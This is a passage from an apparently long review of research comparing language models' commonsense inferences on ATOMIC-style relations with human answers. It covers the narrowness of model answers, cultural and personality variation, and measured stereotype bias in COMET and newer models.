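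### What these comparisons have found

Cheng and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 101 questions about things a sentence leaves unstated, such as the time, the place or the tools someone used. They calculated that if the answers fell into no more than eight groups, 100 answers would usually give a close estimate of the true proportions. One kind of question, about purpose, is almost the same as xIntent. For "putting cheese on the pizza", the answers included getting nutrition and no longer being hungry.

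GPT-4's answers diverged from those of 100 people by 0.59 to 0.68, depending on the prompt and the set of questions. The answers of another 30 people diverged several times less, by 0.18 on one set and 0.06 on the other. GPT-4 is now old, and the test covers few questions.

Cheng and colleagues also built a program to do the grouping and matching. Its scores generally agreed well with those based on human grouping, with rank correlations of around 0.7. The program detected missing answers well, but the correlation fell to about 0.2 when all the answers were present and in the right order and only their proportions were wrong. People should therefore still do the grouping when testing whether a model's answers are too narrow.

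Cheng and colleagues paid 15 cents per answer. At that rate, asking 100 people about all nine of ATOMIC's original relations for 100 events would cost about $13,500, plus the cost of grouping the answers. No one appears to have made this comparison with a leading model of 2025 or 2026.

In the closest recent study, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six models complete 846 word analogies that people had completed several years earlier. Most of the analogies use a fixed list of relations, including cause and effect, as in joke and laughter. Each model completed each analogy 40 times, across four wordings of the prompt.

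Liu and colleagues represented each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. They then averaged the points for each group's answers and measured the similarity between the averages. Two random halves of the human answers had an average similarity of 0.898. The models' similarity to the human answers ranged from 0.781 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.825 for GPT-5-mini, so even the closest model fell short of the similarity between the two human halves. Averages can hide differences in spread, but the same relations showed the most and least similarity between models and people on a second measure that used the full distributions.

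People and models gave nearly the same answers for opposites, but differed more on looser relations. When asked what goes with childhood as a cradle goes with infancy, people tended to name a bed and models a playground. Raters liked both kinds of answer about equally. For "beggar is to poverty as child is to", the models' most common answer was "innocence", which no person gave.

Raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than people's on average, although none of the models matched people's answers closely. The five models scored higher mainly because people also gave many uncommon, weaker answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse. A model can therefore have a higher acceptance rate than people partly because it leaves out the odder answers people give.

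### Whether models' answers vary less than people's

In Liu and colleagues' study, the most common answer to an analogy made up an average of 64 percent of people's answers and 85 percent of the models'. Part of the gap comes from the four open models' settings, which excluded the least likely words. But the two OpenAI models' answers also varied less than people's, even with their normal settings.

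Using several models may not solve the problem. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared seven models from different companies with a group of people on tests of creativity, and the models' answers varied less than the people's on every test. One test was to name uses for everyday objects, such as a table, which is much like the question that produced ATOMIC's unusual uses for a popcorn bucket.

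The best-known evidence that models give a narrow range of answers doesn't include a comparison with people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put each of 100 open-ended questions to each of 25 models 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly wrote that time is a river.

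Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent had a similarity above 0.8. This explains only part of Jiang and colleagues' result, because pairs in their data passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time question with newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers still included a river. But nobody can tell whether that is unusually high without people's answers to the same question.

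Length can also distort the comparison. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and models described how they wanted drone operators to handle their data. The typical model answer was 31 words and covered four themes, while the typical human answer was 12 words and covered one. The models' answers were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for people. Deletion came up less often in the models' answers: 29.6 percent of people wanted their data deleted, but 11.1 percent of the models' answers mentioned it. For ATOMIC's relations, asking both groups for a single short phrase would avoid most of the distortion caused by length.

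Models' answers to multiple-choice surveys are often narrow in the same way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that models imitating individual people used fewer of the available options than people did, and on some questions gave the same answer for everyone. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, several models predicted well which combinations of brand and promotion people would prefer, but none reproduced how much people varied in the quantities they bought. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that repeating a survey didn't help, because a model's answers had nearly the same distribution each time and that distribution still differed from that of human experts.

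In *SocioBench* (2025), most models chose the options people favoured even more often than people did, but Qwen3-32B spread its answers more evenly. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used the most even range of words when completing sentences, but Gemini 2.5 used a more even range than people in word association in one high-temperature setting. More variety doesn't by itself make a model more like people, since random words would also score well on variety.

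It is also unclear why 50 answers from one model should resemble the answers of 50 people. One person who answered the coffee question 50 times would probably repeat "to be helpful" too, even while knowing that some people make coffee because it is their job. A narrow set of answers shows what a model tends to produce, but its knowledge may include many other reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers without retraining.

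A researcher could therefore also ask the model how many people out of 100 would give each reason, as Nguyen and colleagues did for awareness. Suppose the invented model above estimated that about 50 would say "to be helpful" and 15 would say that it is PersonX's job. Its estimates of people's answers would be accurate, even though its own answers varied much less.

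## Whose common sense the answers express

ATOMIC calls everyone PersonX so that its answers will fit anyone. This works well for an event such as breaking an arm, which hurts in any country, but less well for a wedding or an argument with one's parents, because what people expect and feel then depends on where they live and what they are like. The right inference can change with who the event is about and who answers the question.

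Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, varied these separately. They used accounts that students in 15 countries wrote in the 1990s about times when they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Six models read each account in English and named the emotion, a task similar to completing xReact with how PersonX feels. Each model did this 15 times per account, once in the role of a person from each country.

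The writer's country affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than the role it was told to play. It named the right emotion for 80 percent of the accounts from Austria and Malawi, but only 62 percent of those from China. Across the 15 roles, its accuracy ranged only from 72 to 75 percent. Playing a Chinese person raised its score on the Chinese accounts to 67 percent, but over all 15 countries, it averaged 74 percent when the role matched the writer's country, the same as its average for all roles. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Zambian evidently doesn't give it a Zambian's knowledge. The low score for China is harder to interpret, since translation may have made the accounts less clear and no Chinese readers did the same task for comparison.

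A role can still change a model's answers. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) had four smaller models respond to accounts from the same collection as people of 110 nationalities. For a big fight with one's parents, Google's Gemma 2 answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. The models attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans. They matched the writers' own reports of joy at least 85 percent of the time in every country, but their accuracy for shame ranged from 20 to 65 percent. One model explained that a Chinese person would be ashamed of arguing with a spouse about a new house because of Confucian values. A textbook might describe China this way, but that is different from how a particular couple feels.

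### Five countries and two languages

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to applying ATOMIC's method to culture. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, on 65 subjects such as breakfast, punctuality and wedding dowries. They took xNeed, xEffect and oEffect from ATOMIC and added xNext and oNext, which use the same questions as xWant and oWant under new names. None of these five relations covers motives or character.

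Tonga and colleagues gave the model a country and a subject and asked for as many statements as possible, so the model generated the events as well as the inferences. They prompted it in English for all five countries and also in the local language for four of them.

They then had the model extend the statements into chains. For example, given the statement that someone who buys groceries will want to cook, GPT-4o filled in the steps between buying groceries and cooking, then added what people would want to do after cooking. It repeated this for three rounds, and a program merged actions that were nearly the same. After clean-up, there were 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

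Two people per country judged 50 chains in each language, along with the statements in them. All were native speakers who had lived in the country for at least ten years. They answered yes or no to three questions:

- **Correctness:** are both parts of the statement actions, and does the relation describe the link between them?
- **Cultural relevance:** is the statement specific to the country, as opposed to true of many places?
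- **Coherence:** does the whole chain make sense without contradicting itself?

The table gives the average share of "yes" answers, with the average length of all the chains.

| Country and language | Correct | Culturally relevant | Coherent | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% | 11.5 |
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% | 9.6 |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 5.5 |
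| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% | 17.4 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% | 6.3 |
| Japan, English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% | 18.2 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% | 7.4 |

The judges found 82.8 percent of Egypt's Arabic statements correct but only 13.4 percent culturally relevant. Most of the statements were true of other places too, so the low relevance score doesn't show that the model is ignorant of Egypt. England also scored only 40 percent for relevance, although its statements were the most often correct. Cultural relevance measures how distinctive an answer is, and much of what people in any country take for granted is not distinctive.

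Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express cultural knowledge more accurately and coherently in English. Indonesia is a partial exception, with relevance and coherence slightly higher in Indonesian but correctness ten points lower. The reversal is too small to mean much, since the coherence gap is less than one chain in 50. Japan is a clearer exception, but its English chains were more than four times as long as its Japanese ones, which left more room for errors. Length can't fully explain this, because Egypt's English chains were almost as long and nearly all coherent.

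### Two judges, and knowledge or fluency

Two judges are enough to establish a gap as large as Egypt's. If they said yes to an average of 13.4 percent of the Arabic statements, neither can have said yes to more than 26.8 percent of them. At least one judge must have said yes to 56.9 percent or more of the English statements, and so saw a difference of at least 30 points.

Comparisons between countries are much weaker, because different people judged each country's statements and may have had different ideas of what counts as specific to a country. Tonga and colleagues don't report how often the two judges agreed about the statements. In a later task, two people per country scored English-language stories for cultural relevance, and their scores had a correlation of 0.9 for China and Egypt but 0.4 for Indonesia. One of the study's tests has questions from eleven Indonesian provinces, so even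 "Indonesian" may be too broad a label for a single set of answers.

The gap between languages could reflect what GPT-4o knows or how well it writes in each language. It produced far fewer statements in the local languages, such as 2,629 in Japanese compared with 7,565 in English, and may have given only the most obvious ones. The Arabic prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of books and news, but Egyptians mostly use Egyptian Arabic to talk about everyday topics like breakfast.

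Reporting bias is another possible explanation, but the study did not test it. People who write about Egypt in English often write for foreigners, so they describe what is unusual about it, which Egyptians writing for each other have no reason to do. English text would then be the better source for customs that visitors notice, but not necessarily for what Egyptians find obvious.

Some evidence suggests the local-language statements were more useful than their relevance scores imply. Tonga and colleagues added statements to the prompts of smaller models taking multiple-choice tests about Arab and Indonesian culture. When the Arab test was in English, adding Arabic statements raised the average score by 0.4 points, while adding English ones lowered it by 0.7. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 49.3 to 59.6 percent with the Arabic statements and to 53.6 percent with the English ones. But when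 the test was in Arabic, both kinds lowered the average by more than a point.

A more direct test would be to translate the statements in both directions and show them to judges who don't know which language the model used. If the statements originally generated in English still scored higher, fluency could not explain the gap.

### Adding personality to the triple

People in the same town also react differently to the same event. *PCoKG* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) therefore adds the personality of the person involved as a fourth item in ATOMIC's triples. It uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions, such as introvert or extravert. Psychologists have criticised the questionnaire, partly because most people fall between such extremes.

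Li and colleagues began with 19,184 events from the 2020 version of ATOMIC and the nine original relations. Three language models scored each event-relation pair by how differently the 16 types would respond, and filtering by these scores left 95,783 pairs, or 55 percent. Another model answered in the role of a given type. Language models in two further roles debated whether the answer suited the type, and one acting as a judge either accepted it or sent it back with advice. This produced 521,316 inferences.

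In one example, PersonX locks PersonY's keys in PersonY's car. An ENFP, an outgoing and spontaneous type, does it for fun, while an INTJ, a reserved and analytical one, wants to see how quickly PersonY responds. In another, PersonX has made some money. An ISFJ plans to save part of it and spend the rest on family and friends, but an INTP wants to "dive deeper into the theoretical aspects", which fits the type's reputation but has almost nothing to do with money.

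Li and colleagues measured how much the answers depended on type by grouping the answers by meaning and checking how closely the groups matched the types, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.51 for xAttr, 0.26 for xReact and 0.11 for oReact. They take this to mean that personality matters most for how people see themselves. However, xAttr in ATOMIC is about how others would describe PersonX. Li and colleagues changed it to how PersonX would tell the story in the first person, so a difference in tone alone could raise the score.

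Three psychology students who knew the Myers-Briggs types rated 1,440 of the inferences. Their average rating for consistency with the type was 1.63 out of 2, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57). This shows that language models can imitate the theory's descriptions. The study didn't survey real people of each type, so it is unknown whether they would give these answers. PCoKG also can't show how often personality matters, since the first step removed the pairs for which the models predicted it would matter little.

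The practical benefit was modest. In a dialogue test, Li and colleagues gave three models inferences from either an ordinary COMET or a model trained on PCoKG. Both sets of inferences brought the models' replies closer to the reference replies. By BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, COMET, which had no information about personality, achieved roughly three quarters or more of the improvement that the PCoKG-trained model did.

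### From one act to a kind of person

xAttr is the ATOMIC relation that most readily invites stereotypes, because it requires judging a person's character from a single act. The judgement applies to nobody in particular while PersonX is anonymous, but once the event mentions a name, a job or a religion, a model can draw on whatever its training text contains about such people. Human raters may not catch the problem, because a rater who shares a prejudice will accept it as common sense.

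Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how much prejudice two collections of common sense contain. They define prejudice as a negative view of a whole group and favouritism as a positive one. For a group t, the prejudice score is:

O⁻(t) = 100 × |S⁻(t)| / |S(t)|

Here |S(t)| is the number of statements about the group and |S⁻(t)| is the number that are negative. If 8 of 200 statements about lawyers are negative, lawyers score 4. The favouritism score uses the positive statements instead. The variance of the scores measures how much they differ between groups in a collection.

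Mehrabi and colleagues collected statements containing any of 329 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions. One classifier labelled each statement's sentiment, or emotional tone, and another labelled its regard, meaning how good or bad it makes the group look. They hid the group's name from both classifiers so that it could not affect the labels.

| Collection | Positive or negative by sentiment | Positive or negative by regard | Highest share of negative regard for one group |
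|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% | 17% |
| GenericsKB (sentences from websites) | 36.5% | 38.6% | 100% |

These figures are rough. When the regard classifier labeled a ConceptNet statement prejudiced, people agreed only about a third of the time, and it missed 30 percent of the statements that people called prejudiced. People also often disagreed with each other. The method is therefore better for comparing collections than for counting prejudiced statements.

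Models trained on ConceptNet showed more bias than ConceptNet itself. Mehrabi and colleagues had a version of COMET write ten answers per relation for every group. For religious groups, about 25 percent of the answers showed negative regard on average, more than for any single group in ConceptNet. In USC Viterbi's *Water is wet. Dogs bark. There are 24 hours in a day*, Pei Zhou, one of the researchers, describes this as bias being amplified.

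Some of the increase probably came from the questions. The researchers used all 34 relations for every group, including Causes. When they asked what "Mexican" causes, COMET generated "poverty". A collection can leave such an entry blank, but COMET always generates something. Prompting a model with xAttr carries the same risk, because answering the question requires judging a person by one act.

Mehrabi and colleagues also retrained COMET on only the neutral statements. The share of its answers that people judged neutral rose from 55.8 to 60.5 percent, but the share they judged valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent. Cleaning the training triples also does not remove what the underlying language model had already learned. In *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) built COMET from three language models and found that the larger ones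 were more biased in some categories. They attribute this to the larger models learning more in pretraining.

None of these percentages is for ATOMIC. The nearest evidence is *Commonsense or Stereotype*, an undated student project by Huo, Yu and colleagues. They took two versions of COMET trained on the 2020 ATOMIC and gave them 400 events with either male or female names. The differences in tone were small and did not always follow stereotypes. One version used angry words more often for men, and the other used them more often for women. But in both versions, the answers for "PersonX" were closer to the answers for male names than to those for female names. The placeholder may therefore be less neutral than it looks, although the project reports only that the difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

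Newer studies find that names still affect models' answers, though in less predictable ways. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, had three open models choose a reason for someone's success or failure, which is close to what xReason asks. They scored each group by adding and subtracting the probabilities of the four possible reasons:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

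A positive d means the model mostly credits or blames the person, and a negative d means it mostly points to circumstances. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their results do not fully fit this conclusion, because the models also often blamed French, German and Japanese people for their failures.

In the most recent measurement, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two names. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male, but this tendency depended heavily on the sentence. A few events are therefore not enough to test a model for this kind of bias.

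Reasoning before answering can also change the result. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1's bias score on word associations about careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028 with reasoning, but its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash on either topic. These tests measured word associations, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison between groups for ATOMIC's relations on a leading 2026 model.

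### Whether one general answer is enough

There is a practical case for giving everyone the same answer. Most of ATOMIC's events contain no details about PersonX, so the most common answer is the best available guess. Giving GPT-4o a role with the writer's nationality made almost no difference to its average accuracy, and adding a personality type improved dialogue less than ordinary inferences had. These labels also introduce errors, such as the assumption that a Chinese spouse must feel ashamed.

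But a general answer reflects some people's lives more than others'. Tonga and colleagues describe ATOMIC and the collections that followed it as largely Western-centric. GPT-4o was 18 points less accurate about the feelings of Chinese students than Austrian ones, and a user could not have known this from its answers. An acceptance rate can hide the same problem. If 95 percent of American raters and 55 percent of Egyptian raters accept an inference, and nine raters in ten are American and the rest are Egyptian, the overall rate is 91 percent.

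The objection matters more for some relations than for others. Making coffee requires coffee in both Cairo and Chicago, so a single answer to xNeed is often enough. Feelings and impressions of character vary more, so for xReact and xAttr researchers should at least state where their raters live and report each group's acceptance rate separately. If the setting matters, they can also describe it in the event. "PersonX argues with the parents she lives with, a week before her wedding" gives a model more relevant detail than PersonX's nationality does, and is less likely to elicit stereotypes.

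Researchers have not settled how finely to divide people. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ask whether developers should fit a model to an average user or to narrowly defined groups, and argue that current models already treat whole countries as too uniform. Smaller groups would represent people better, but each one needs its own raters. At the rate Cheng and colleagues paid, asking 100 people in each of 15 countries about nine relations for 100 events would cost about $200,000.
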